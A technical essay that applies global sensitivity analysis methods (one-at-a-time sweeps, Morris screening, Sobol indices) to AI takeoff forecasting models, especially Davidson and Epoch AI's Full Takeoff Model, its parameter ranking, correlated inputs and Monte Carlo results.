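The condition about the baseline matters. In the original example, a sweep from a baseline of 2 OOMs and 3 years per OOM produces a swing of 12 years for the gap but only 4 years for the pace, even though the two inputs are equally important.

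### More inputs and wider uncertainty

The pace could itself be a product of two inputs, the research needed per OOM and the years needed per unit of research, which makes three inputs in total. Suppose each has a standard deviation equal to its mean. This isn't extreme for a takeoff model, since a lognormal input has this spread if it has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.3 of its median.

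First-order effects now explain only 3/7 of the variance. Interactions between pairs of inputs explain another 3/7, and the interaction among all three explains 1/7. More generally, if a product has k independent inputs, all with coefficient of variation v, the formula from Owen and colleagues gives:

share of variance from first-order effects = k × v² / [(1 + v²)^k − 1]

| Standard deviation ÷ mean | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 10 inputs |
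|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 97% | 94% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 79% | 30% |
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 1% |

Even when first-order effects explain only 1% of the variance, OAT still ranks the inputs of the product correctly under the conditions above, so a published ranking can be right despite a large interaction. But the sweep's range of outputs can be far too narrow. If all ten inputs in the bottom row rise by one standard deviation, takeoff takes 1,024 times as long as at the baseline, while raising any one of them alone only doubles the time.

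### Years or orders of magnitude

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(takeoff time) = log(gap) + log(years per OOM)

In the two-input example, the high value of each input is three times its low value. Changing either input from low to high therefore adds 0.48 to the base-10 logarithm of the takeoff time, whatever the value of the other. On this logarithmic scale, the first-order and total indices are all 0.50, the standard deviation in Morris screening is zero, and the sweep gives the same result from any baseline. The interaction disappears even though the model and its inputs are unchanged, so the 11% interaction found for takeoff time in years depends on the output scale as well as on the model.

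The change can be much larger. Plischke (2013), in *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, gives the example Y = exp(X₁ + 2X₂), with independent standard normal inputs. The first-order indices are 0.012 and 0.364, so interactions account for 62% of the variance. For the logarithm of Y, the indices are 0.2 and 0.8 and there is no interaction. Estimates of the indices also converged on the logarithmic scale but not on the original one. These are reasons to use logarithms, but Plischke warns that the results do not readily translate back to the original scale.

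Changing the scale can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a takeoff lasts one year unless it is slowed by one or both of two independent obstacles, each of which would make it ten times longer. One obstacle has a 10% chance of occurring and the other has a 50% chance. When the output is in years, the less likely obstacle has a first-order index of 0.50 and the more likely one 0.17, because most of the variance comes from the rare hundred-year takeoffs, which need both obstacles. On the logarithmic scale, the indices are 0.26 and 0.74, so the more likely obstacle ranks first. The two obstacles have identical OAT swings on either scale because OAT doesn't account for their probabilities.

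*Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a groundwater study, expected an input that mattered on one scale to matter on the other. That is often reasonable, but the example above shows that the order of the inputs can change. The choice of scale should depend on the question. A logarithmic scale suits a reader who cares as much about the difference between six months and a year as about the difference between ten years and twenty. Another option is to use one of the moment-independent measures that Plischke shows give the same result on both scales.

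### An explosion with two conditions

Logarithms do not help with outputs that are yes-or-no answers. In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed 1. Efficiency returns depend on how fast effective compute grows as AI improves. Capability returns depend on how fast the share of human-only research tasks shrinks. The outcome depends on the smaller of the two, so very high efficiency returns can't make up for low capability returns.

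Reduce this to two independent conditions, A and B, each with a probability of one half. The output Y is 1 if both hold, meaning that there is an explosion, and 0 otherwise. OAT gives these results:

| Baseline | Effect of changing A | Effect of changing B |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0 | 0 |
| Only A holds | 0 | 1 |
| Only B holds | 1 | 0 |
| Both hold | 1 | 1 |

An author who starts where both conditions fail and varies one input at a time finds no explosion in any run. They could conclude that neither input matters and that the absence of an explosion is robust, but a quarter of the possible combinations of inputs produce one.

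Sobol indices don't use a baseline. The variance of Y is 3/16. The chance of an explosion is one half if A holds and zero otherwise, so the variance of that chance is 1/16. The first-order index of A is therefore 1/3, and B has the same index. The interaction between A and B accounts for the remaining 1/3, so each has a total index of 2/3.

In Morris screening, the elementary effect of A is 1 when B holds and 0 when B fails. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. With ten starting points, the screening misses A only if B fails at every step involving A, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

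Learning that A fails rules out an explosion, which reduces the variance to zero. Learning that A holds raises the chance of an explosion from 25% to 50%, which increases the variance from 3/16 to 1/4. On average, learning whether A holds removes a third of the variance, while a research project that determined whether each condition holds would remove all of it.

When the probabilities differ, the less likely condition is more important. If A has a 10% chance and B a 90% chance, only B holds in the most likely baseline, so OAT shows the full effect for A and none for B. OAT ranks them correctly, since the first-order indices are 0.89 for A and 0.01 for B. But if A stays at 10% and B has only a 20% chance, both conditions fail in the most likely baseline and OAT shows no effect for either. Interaction accounts for 73% of the variance in this case. The Sobol estimates would also be noisy,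 because only about 20 in 1,000 random runs (2%) would produce an explosion.

In other models, one input can make up for another. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, growth is explosive if the combined strength of technological and economic feedback loops overcomes diminishing returns. In the simplest version of such a model, either of two conditions is enough. OAT finds the full effect for each input if both conditions fail at the baseline, and no effect if both hold. These results are reversed when both conditions are necessary. Each input's first-order and total Sobol indices are 1/3 and 2/3 in both cases, so the analyst has to look at the individual runs to tell whether both conditions are necessary or either is enough.

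### Thresholds in a smooth model

A smooth model can have the same problem if its author asks a yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether it exceeds a threshold. Owen and colleagues point out that this can create interactions of every order even when the function is purely additive.

In the first example, suppose the question is whether takeoff takes less than three years. The answer is yes only when a small gap is combined with a fast pace, which gives a takeoff of 2 years. The one-at-a-time sweep starts from 4 OOMs and 2 years per OOM, and its shortest takeoff is 4 years, so the answer is always no and both swings are zero. The table compares the results for either input.

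| Output | OAT swing | Morris μ* and standard deviation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 8 | 8 and 4 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Base-10 logarithm of years | 0.48 | 0.48 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Under three years? | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

### When a sweep can be trusted

OAT tends to rank inputs well when each input's effect is smooth, keeps the same sign and is never zero across the range of the other inputs. The product of gap and pace meets these conditions because a larger gap always means a longer takeoff. The explosion example does not, because A has no effect when B fails. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes a similar failure in a model that estimates the probability of disease from two tests. Changing the probability of a positive result on either test alone has little effect on the estimate,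 but changing both together has a large effect.

A one-at-a-time sweep can miss an effect that changes sign even when the model has no threshold, as in the earlier example of Y = X₁ × X₂. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, analyse a larger case, a sum of four variables that each average zero and are each multiplied by an uncertain weight. Varying any one weight while everything else stays at its average leaves the sum unchanged, yet the total index of the most important weight is 0.58.

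OAT may rank inputs correctly but misjudge the size of their effects when an effect shrinks without changing sign. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) uses the test function Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, with every input between 0 and 1 and a baseline of 0.1. With the other inputs at baseline, moving X₂ across its full range changes the output by 0.1, compared with 1 for X₄. The effect of X₂ is 0.5 when averaged over all values of X₃.

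A modeller who knows where a threshold is can make OAT more reliable by reporting how far the model is from it. Suppose the two returns in the explosion example range from 0.5 to 1.5. With a yes-or-no output, OAT finds that neither input has an effect when both baseline values are 0.95, and that each has the full effect when both are 1.05. If the output is instead the smaller of the two returns, varying either input across its range changes the output by 0.45 from the first baseline and 0.55 from the second. OAT now detects both inputs, and a small change in the best guesses no longer reverses the result.

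## The Full Takeoff Model: ranking parameters one at a time

The Full Takeoff Model is the simulation behind Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson designed it, and Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and see the results.

The model measures takeoff speed from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. A task counts as automated once AI could "readily" automate it, meaning that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

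### The loop in four steps

The model follows the compute-centric loop described earlier and adds detail to each part. At each time step:

1. It multiplies software efficiency, computing power per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It uses a curve to convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. It also checks whether there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone doing those tasks, though this is rarely the limit.
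3. It combines the work of AI, people and physical capital in software research, hardware research and the ordinary production of goods and services.
4. It updates software and hardware to reflect the research, and spending on chips to reflect economic output.

The third step in Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* consists of three CES production functions, one for each kind of production. The size of the workforce and the general productivity of the economy follow paths set in advance, so AI can't speed up research outside software and hardware.

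The curve in the second step depends on the effective compute needed to train AGI (10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, at Davidson's best guess) and the effective FLOP gap, which is the distance from the 20% point to AGI (4 OOMs). The model puts the 1% point half a gap below the 20% point, at 10^30. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* describes this spacing as partly a convenience. Davidson thought the distance from 1% to 20% was at least as large as that from 20% to 100%, but building that into the curve would have ruled out many scenarios with a large gap, because those scenarios would have implied that the AI of the time could already do far more work than it did.

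Automation raises output in two ways. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running more AI on the automated tasks raises output further, but only up to a limit, because the remaining human tasks become a bottleneck. When AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor between:

1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

Here ρ is the CES parameter for how easily one task can replace another. Davidson's best guess of −0.5 makes the second exponent 3, so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The same reasoning applies to research.

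This simple version leaves out physical capital, which the full model treats as a further bottleneck. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise economic output about 6-fold and hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the equivalent of capital is the computing power available for experiments.

Human investment also speeds up during the simulation, because investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate 6% of tasks. Human and capital inputs to hardware research then grow by about 17% a year and human inputs to software research by about 25%, while worldwide spending on AI computing doubles roughly every three years. AI developers also devote a rapidly growing share of the world's chips to the largest training run, until that share reaches a cap.

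### The best-guess run

Davidson's eight-year estimate without AI automation averages two growth rates. Effective compute in the largest training run grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while that run's share of the world's chips is rising, and by about 0.4 OOMs a year after that. The full model includes bottlenecks that this calculation leaves out, which lengthen the takeoff to about 12 years. Adding AI automation shortens it to about five years, with full automation in 2044.

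These inputs are now out of date. When Davidson published them, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and effective compute in the interactive model grew about 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update*, an essay from early 2025, uses newer data from Epoch that show growth of about 12-fold a year. It also estimates that the best AI systems of 2024, with about 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. On Davidson's curve, full automation would then need about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, nearly four OOMs less than the original estimate.

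The essay reports the date of full automation after each change and after both:

| Compute needed for full automation | Original growth | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 2040 | late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 | late 2028 |

The interactive model's starting date of 2040 is four years earlier than the date in Davidson's summary. One likely reason is an option that lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer, which Davidson says brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

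With both updates, the time from the investors' "wake-up" to full automation falls from four years to two or three.

### Seven parameters in order

For the sensitivity analysis, Davidson gave each parameter a "conservative" value, which makes takeoff slower, and an "aggressive" value, which makes it faster. Davidson and Epoch then ran a one-at-a-time sweep between these values. Davidson concluded that these parameters matter most for takeoff speed, in this order:

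1. The effective compute needed to train AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. The parallelisation penalty, which determines how much faster research goes when research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is for AI to automate software and hardware research than the rest of the economy.
6. How much the cognitive tasks AI can't yet do hold back research.
7. How far longer thinking by AI can reduce the training compute needed for full automation.

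The compute needed for AGI ranks first even though takeoff speed depends on the distance between two milestones, which the sweep keeps fixed. Davidson attributes this to the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. If AGI is easy to train, this share is still small when takeoff begins, so developers can cross much of the gap just by raising it. The share may already be at its cap if AGI is hard to train. In the calculation without automation, developers would cross 4 OOMs in under six years instead of eight if the share kept rising.

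The ranking applies only to takeoff speed, and some parameters affect the date of AGI in the opposite direction. A larger gap slows takeoff, but it brings AGI forward if the compute needed for AGI stays the same, because AI that can do 20% of tasks then arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. An "aggressive" (smaller) gap therefore delays AGI.

Davidson's summary ranks the parameters but doesn't give the sizes of their swings. Readers can't tell whether the first parameter matters several times as much as the second or only slightly more, or whether a small change to the input ranges would swap them. Epoch AI calls the parameter-importance analysis "superficial" and recommends the Monte Carlo analysis as the better summary of what the model implies.

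### A parameter tied to the historical record

The third-ranked parameter, the parallelisation penalty, has a problem of its own. The penalty is λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth equation given earlier. At the interactive model's best guess of 0.7, twice as many researchers produce 2^0.7, or 1.6, times as much research. The appendix to Davidson's full report gives the relation between λ and the returns to research when research inputs grow steadily:

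growth of output = λ × r × growth of inputs

In this equation, r is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of research, excluding duplicated work. Davidson estimates r from historical data on how fast inputs and output grew. Computing power per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, so λ × r must be about 5, and lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raises r from 5 to 10. Davidson points out that these two changes cancel out exactly in a forecast with steady growth. When input growth speeds up, however, a lower λ delays the response of hardware progress and so slows takeoff.

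Lowering λ while keeping r fixed makes research less productive than it was in the data Davidson used to estimate r. Part of the third-ranked swing may therefore come from values that no longer fit those data. Recalculating r for each value of λ would be a fairer test and would probably reduce the swing, but it would change two parameters at once.

### The reviewer's request

Before publication, Davidson asked a reviewer how to change the sensitivity analysis. The unnamed reviewer's answers were published with permission in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer objected that the sweep shows how takeoff speed depends on one parameter when the others are at their defaults, which is misleading if the parameter's effect changes when the others have different values.

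The reviewer asked for at least one of four alternatives. The first was the effect of each parameter on takeoff speed and the date of AGI, averaged over the possible values of all the others, which is the kind of average that first-order Sobol indices summarise. The second was the same calculation for the interaction between each pair of parameters, of which there are 21 for the seven parameters in Davidson's list. The third and fourth were the correlations of the outputs with each parameter and with each pair's interaction term, across all the Monte Carlo runs.

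The correlations would have needed no new model runs, since Epoch had already done 10,000. The reviewer recognised that they are harder to interpret than the averaged effects, because the Monte Carlo analysis samples some parameters jointly. If a low compute requirement usually comes with a small gap, the correlation between the compute requirement and takeoff speed includes some of the gap's effect. The averaged effects would have needed new runs, but repeating the sweep from 20 random baselines would take only 300 for the seven ranked parameters.

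Davidson's published summary includes other things this reviewer recommended, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of AI ability as a tide rising over a landscape of human tasks. It also says the gap is probably wider than the 4 OOMs between the easiest and hardest language benchmarks, a figure the reviewer wanted Davidson to treat as a lower bound. But Davidson did not adopt the reviewer's proposal for the ranking, which still comes from moving each parameter while the others stay fixed.

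The reviewer's criticism of the evidence for the gap also affects the ranking, because a parameter's swing depends on its range. Davidson considered gaps from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible after weighing several kinds of evidence, including brain size comparisons that suggested about 2 OOMs. The reviewer argued that several of these figures are lower bounds. If one piece of evidence implies a gap of at least 2 OOMs and another implies at least 4, the gap is at least 4, and averaging the two underestimates it. On this argument, the low end of the range should move up, which would remove some of the fastest takeoffs from the sweep.

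### What the ranking can support

The sweep suits a reader who disagrees with Davidson about one parameter and accepts the other best guesses. The answer may be quite different for a reader who starts from other values. Davidson's full report has a clear example, since Epoch ran several scenarios both with and without AI automation. The table gives the takeoff from 20% to 100% automation in Davidson's medium scenario:

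| Parameter values | With AI automation | Without AI automation |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

Removing automation adds half a year to the aggressive scenario, nine years to the best-guess one and almost 20 years to the conservative one. The proportional effect varies much less, from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. Davidson summarises it as a speed-up of about 2.5 times, which describes the effect better than a number of years would. For the same reason, parameter swings would probably be more stable across baselines if measured as ratios rather than in years.

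The parallelisation penalty, λ, behaves similarly. In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds (2023)*, Trent Kannegieter argues that competition and secrecy make AI researchers duplicate much more work than Davidson assumed. Changing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the other parameters at their best-guess values. A commenter found that the same change causes a two-year delay with aggressive settings, and Kannegieter replied that the delay is longer than five years with conservative ones.

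Under the aggressive settings, full automation comes in 2027 before the change. Counted from the report's publication in 2023, a two-year delay makes the wait about half as long again, whereas the five-year delay adds less than a third to the best-guess wait. The effect is therefore smaller in years but larger in proportion. (These figures are for the date of full automation, not for takeoff speed.)

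Davidson's order may still be right, since swings can change size without changing rank. In *Takeoff speeds update*, for example, lowering the compute requirement brings full automation forward by eight years at the original growth rate and by about six at the faster one. Speeding up growth brings it forward by about five years with the original requirement and by about three with the lower one. The requirement has the larger effect in both cases, so a sweep from either baseline would have ranked these two changes correctly.

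Some evidence for ranking the compute requirement first in Davidson's list also doesn't depend on a single baseline. Davidson repeated the Monte Carlo analysis with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, and the median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. Every other parameter varied in those runs, although some of the effect may come from the gap, which tends to be smaller when the requirement is lower. The lower rankings have no comparable support, and the case for third place is especially weak because λ and r are linked. The whole ranking also uses the 2023 baseline, and the best guess for the compute requirement has since moved by nearly four orders of magnitude.

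The sweep doesn't justify ignoring parameters outside the top seven, such as the growth rates of investment in different areas of AI. Davidson expects these rates to be high or low together, but the sweep varies each one separately. Several modest swings could add up to a large one if all the rates changed at once.

Some readers have used the model to find out why they disagree with a forecast. In the comments on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a LessWrong post about the report, one reader encouraged others to go through the top five to ten variables and change them one by one to the values they believed. A comment there describes doing this with an earlier forecast and finding that the largest disagreement was over the compute needed to train AGI. This is a sensible use of a sweep because it replaces the author's low and high values with two people's actual estimates.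 Each person should run it from their own baseline, however, because the number of years attributed to one disagreement depends on whose values are used for the other parameters.

The ranking is a weaker guide to what to research, because it doesn't reflect how much researchers could learn about each parameter. The compute needed for AGI had the largest swing in 2023, but Davidson had only rough biological comparisons for estimating it. By 2025, *Takeoff speeds update* could estimate it from how much research work existing AI could do. That calculation also requires a value for the gap, so better evidence about the gap would now improve the estimates of both top-ranked parameters.

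Some of the reviewer's objections concern assumptions that have no parameter to vary. In Davidson's model, better software multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. The reviewer cited a comparison of two neural network designs, LSTMs and the newer transformers, in which the advantage of transformers grew with compute. If that trend held from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP, the model would underestimate the benefit of one such advance by a factor of about 150. Three such advances would make the error several million-fold, or more than 6 OOMs, which is larger than the best-guess gap.

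## The Full Takeoff Model: correlated inputs and interactions

Davidson and Epoch also ran the Full Takeoff Model 10,000 times with all its inputs varying together. In this Monte Carlo analysis, the median takeoff from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks lasts about three years, compared with five in the best-guess run. Part of the difference is due to some inputs depending on others. A sweep around the best guess can't represent this dependence.

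### How Davidson drew the inputs

In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, half the draws for nearly every parameter fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half fall between the best guess and the aggressive value. Draws are log-uniform within each half, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The best guess is therefore the median, and no draw falls outside the conservative and aggressive values.

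However, the best guess usually differs from the mean. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's best guess for the returns to software research is 1.25, with a range of 0.8 to 5. Half the draws fall between 0.8 and 1.25 and the rest between 1.25 and 5, so the mean is about 1.86.

The compute needed to train AGI is the exception. Davidson took its distribution from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's framework for estimating the compute needed for transformative AI from comparisons with brains and evolution. He raised the distribution by one OOM because AGI is a stricter standard than transformative AI. He also cut the probability that training needs more compute than evolution used, from 10% to 4%.

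The instructions for the published code of Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* describe the sampling differently. They treat the conservative, best-guess and aggressive values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, which would put one draw in ten outside Davidson's range. The two rules give the same medians but different tails, so reproducing the fastest and slowest takeoffs requires knowing which rule Epoch used.

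### Correlations and impossible combinations

Davidson also made some inputs tend to be high or low together. The most important correlations are:

- A strong one between the growth rates of investment in different areas of AI. If spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research probably does too.
- A medium one between the compute needed for AGI and the effective FLOP gap. AGI might need an expensive kind of training, such as practice on tasks that take months. In that case, AI could probably do 20% of tasks with far less compute than AGI needs.
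- A medium one between a low compute requirement and fast investment growth, since investment would be starting from a lower base.

All of these correlations make extreme takeoffs more common, because they pair inputs that push takeoff speed in the same direction. If two inputs have equal, additive effects on the logarithm of takeoff time, a correlation of 0.5 between them raises the variance of that logarithm by half. Davidson thinks the correlations are probably too strong, which would make the extreme results too extreme, but notes that the limits on each input's range have the opposite effect.

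Some combinations contradict what AI could already do in 2023. Davidson rejected any draw implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of R&D, and redrew every parameter except the compute requirement until the draw passed. (Cotra had already adjusted the requirement for the fact that AGI didn't seem close.)

This restriction mostly removes large gaps. On the model's curve, AI that can do 1% of tasks needs less compute than AGI by one and a half times the gap, and the largest training run had already used about 10^24.5 FLOP. Keeping the AI of 2023 below 1% therefore requires, in OOMs:

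gap < (compute needed for AGI − 24.5) / 1.5

The gap can be at most about 7.7 OOMs if AGI needs 10^36 FLOP (Davidson gives 7.5), 4.3 if it needs 10^31, and 2.3 if it needs 10^28. A large gap is therefore impossible when AGI needs little compute, so the inputs would depend on one another even if Davidson had set every correlation to zero.

A one-at-a-time sweep can easily combine input values that are implausible together. For example, lowering the compute requirement to 10^30 FLOP while leaving the gap at 4 OOMs would put 1% automation at 10^24 FLOP, which is less than developers had already used.

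### The distribution of takeoff speeds

The table gives takeoff speeds, measured as the years from 20% to 100% automation, for runs that reach 100% by 2100. The last column comes from a second Monte Carlo analysis with a lower compute requirement for AGI.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks | Software and hardware R&D tasks | All cognitive tasks, median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
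| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 28.0 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

Takeoff is slower for R&D tasks because in many runs they are much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In those runs, by the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it can already do most of the research, and AI progress has sped up. This speedup shortens takeoff in the wider economy but not in R&D.

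Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude halves the 90th percentile but takes only 0.3 years off the 10th. For R&D tasks, the 10th percentile rises from 1.6 years to 1.7. The requirement therefore seems to affect slow takeoffs much more than fast ones, at least when the output is measured in years.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, an introduction on the model's website, gives a median of 3.6 years instead of 2.9, presumably because it uses a different version of the inputs. Davidson also widened the model's range by eye to allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays the model leaves out. The adjusted range runs from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th, with a median of 3.

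### Why the median is three years and the best guess is five

Davidson attributes part of the difference to rejecting impossible combinations of inputs. This lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which shortens the median takeoff to about four years. He attributes the remaining year to the possibility that R&D is significantly easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Interpolating between the percentiles suggests that about two-thirds of the runs that reach full automation have a faster takeoff than the run with every input at its best guess. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website, gives a mean takeoff of 5.1 years. This is close to the best-guess figure, but that seems to be a coincidence, because a minority of very slow takeoffs pulls the mean up.

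The best-guess run is much more typical in its date for full automation, which is 2044, compared with a Monte Carlo median of 2043. This may be because the two changes partly cancel. A smaller gap delays full automation if the compute requirement stays the same, and easier automation of R&D brings it forward, but both shorten the takeoff.

This affects the sizes of the swings in Davidson's sweep. An input that doubles the takeoff time adds five years to the best-guess run but only 2.9 to the median one. Starting the sweep from a gap of 3.3 OOMs, with R&D somewhat easier to automate, would give more representative swings. But the sweep would still use a single baseline and miss the interactions described below.

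### Training requirements, the gap and the supply of chips

The compute needed for AGI also affects how quickly developers can cross the gap, because if AGI is easy to train, they have more room to raise the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could rise by 3 to 4 OOMs, but that the remaining room would shrink to 1 or 2 OOMs by 2030.

Davidson's growth rates without AI automation, 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterwards, make the interaction easy to calculate. The rising share contributes the difference of 0.3. If the share can still rise by R OOMs when takeoff starts, the time T needed to cross a gap of G OOMs satisfies:

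0.4T + (0.3T or R, whichever is smaller) = G

The table gives the solutions in years.

| Gap | No room for the share to rise | 1 OOM of room | 2 OOMs of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 4 OOMs | 10.0 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 6 OOMs | 15.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |

The second OOM of room shortens takeoff by 2.5 years when the gap is 6 OOMs, by 1.8 years when it is 4, and not at all when it is 2, because developers cross a small gap before using up the first OOM of room. Starting from the middle cell, shrinking the gap to 2 OOMs shortens takeoff by 4.6 years, and adding an OOM of room shortens it by 1.8. Adding these two results from a sweep would give a predicted takeoff of 1.1 years with both changes, but the model gives 2.9 years.

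The middle of the table is also less likely than it looks. A low compute requirement tends to go with a small gap and plenty of room, and a high requirement with the opposite. Plausible runs therefore cluster towards the top right corner (2.9 years) and the bottom left (15 years). A sweep that changes only the gap or only the room moves along a single row or column, so it reaches neither corner.

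### A smaller gap speeds up takeoff but delays AGI

If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, shrinking the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 moves the 20% point up from 10^32 to 10^34 and the 1% point from 10^30 to 10^33. Takeoff is shorter, but AI starts helping with research later.

A smaller gap also delays the investors' "wake-up". Until then, human and capital inputs to hardware research grow by only about 4% a year, and human inputs to software research by 20%.

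The sign of the gap's effect therefore depends on the output, and so does the effect of correlating the gap with the compute requirement. A high requirement and a large gap both slow takeoff, so a positive correlation between them widens the range of takeoff speeds. The same correlation narrows the range of AGI dates, because a high requirement delays AGI while a large gap brings it forward.

Davidson relies on this interaction to argue that AGI will probably arrive after 2060 only if the compute requirement is high and the gap is narrow. If AGI is hard to train but the gap is wide, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy or noticeably accelerates research arrives much sooner and speeds up the rest of the work. Davidson acknowledges exceptions, such as very poor returns to research. A one-at-a-time sweep from the best guess couldn't support this argument, because it never changes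 both inputs together.

The result also depends on what stays fixed while the gap changes. If the hardest tasks proved harder to automate than Davidson assumed, but estimates for the easier ones didn't change, the requirement for AGI might rise to 10^39 FLOP while the 20% point stayed at 10^32, making the gap 7 OOMs. On the model's curve, the 1% point would then fall from 10^30 to 10^28.5. Investors would start to increase spending earlier because the hardest tasks were harder, which is an artefact of how the model spaces its tasks. A modeller who used the 20% and 100% points as the two inputs, instead of the 100% point and the gap, would get different swings and different Sobol indices from the same model.

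### Bottlenecks matter more as automation spreads

The CES parameter ρ sets the ceiling on how much output can rise when AI automates a share x of tasks:

1/(1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

The exponent is 3 at Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5 and 1.5 at ρ = −2, which means a tighter bottleneck.

| Share automated | Ceiling at ρ = −2 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 | Effect of changing ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
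| 50% | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 75% | 8-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 90% | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 32-fold |

Taking logarithms removed the interaction in the product of gap and pace, but it doesn't remove this one. The logarithm of the ceiling is (1 + 1/(−ρ)) multiplied by −log(1−x), so the effect of ρ still depends on x.

The effect on takeoff speed is smaller than the bottom of the table might suggest. Davidson explains the model's results with a toy calculation in which automation speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1−x), the least it could do. The last 80% of the tasks then takes 40% as long as without automation, which matches the roughly 2.5-fold speed-up in the full simulation. If progress instead sped up by the full ceiling, takeoff time would be proportional to:

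∫ (1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ)) dx

Raising ρ from −2 to −0.5 shortens the takeoff from x = 20% to 100% by a factor of 2.2. The factor is 1.8 between 20% and 50% and 4.5 between 50% and 100%. The overall factor is closer to 1.8 because the early stretch takes most of the time. The measured effect of ρ is therefore much larger if takeoff is defined as starting at 50% automation instead of 20%.

Growth in the number of human researchers has the opposite pattern. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, ignoring bottlenecks, software research input grows at a rate of:

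(1−x) × growth of human input + x × growth of effective compute

With Davidson's rough rates of 25% a year for people and 100% for AI, each contributes 20 percentage points when AI does 20% of the tasks. When AI does 75% of the tasks, people contribute 6 points and AI contributes 75. Investment in human researchers therefore matters mainly before takeoff and in its early stages.

### What a global analysis would take

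Nobody seems to have published a global sensitivity analysis of this model. The website has two Monte Carlo analyses, the one-at-a-time sweep, and a comparison of scenarios. Epoch AI's code has scripts for these kinds of analysis but none for Morris screening or Sobol indices. Davidson's report doesn't include a global sensitivity analysis either, and critics who reran the model, such as Kannegieter, changed one or a few inputs at a time.

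Computing Sobol indices would take a manageable number of runs. The matrix scheme takes N(k + 2) runs for k inputs and a base sample size of N, so the seven inputs in Davidson's ranking would take 9,000 runs with N = 1,000. Epoch has already done more than 9,000. Thirty inputs would take 32,000.

The scheme also assumes independent inputs, which is a harder problem. If a row of the first matrix has a compute requirement of 10^28 and a gap of 2 OOMs, replacing the gap with a value from the second matrix might raise it to 7 OOMs, a combination that contradicts what AI could do in 2023. Even when the new combination is possible, the swap destroys the correlation between the inputs.

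Correlation also changes what the indices mean. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where both inputs have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5. This model has no interactions, but learning either input also provides information about the other. Each first-order index is 0.75 and each total index is 0.25. The first-order indices therefore sum to 1.5, and the total index minus the first-order index is −0.5 for each input, so this difference no longer measures interaction.

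First-order indices remain useful for deciding what to research, and an analyst could estimate them by fitting curves to the existing 10,000 runs. For two inputs at once, dividing the runs into a 10-by-10 grid would leave an average of 100 per cell, enough to estimate roughly how much learning both inputs would reduce uncertainty in the output. The copy of Davidson's report on Coefficient Giving's website already includes a chart of AGI dates against takeoff speeds across the runs, and an analyst could use the same data to plot takeoff speed against the inputs.

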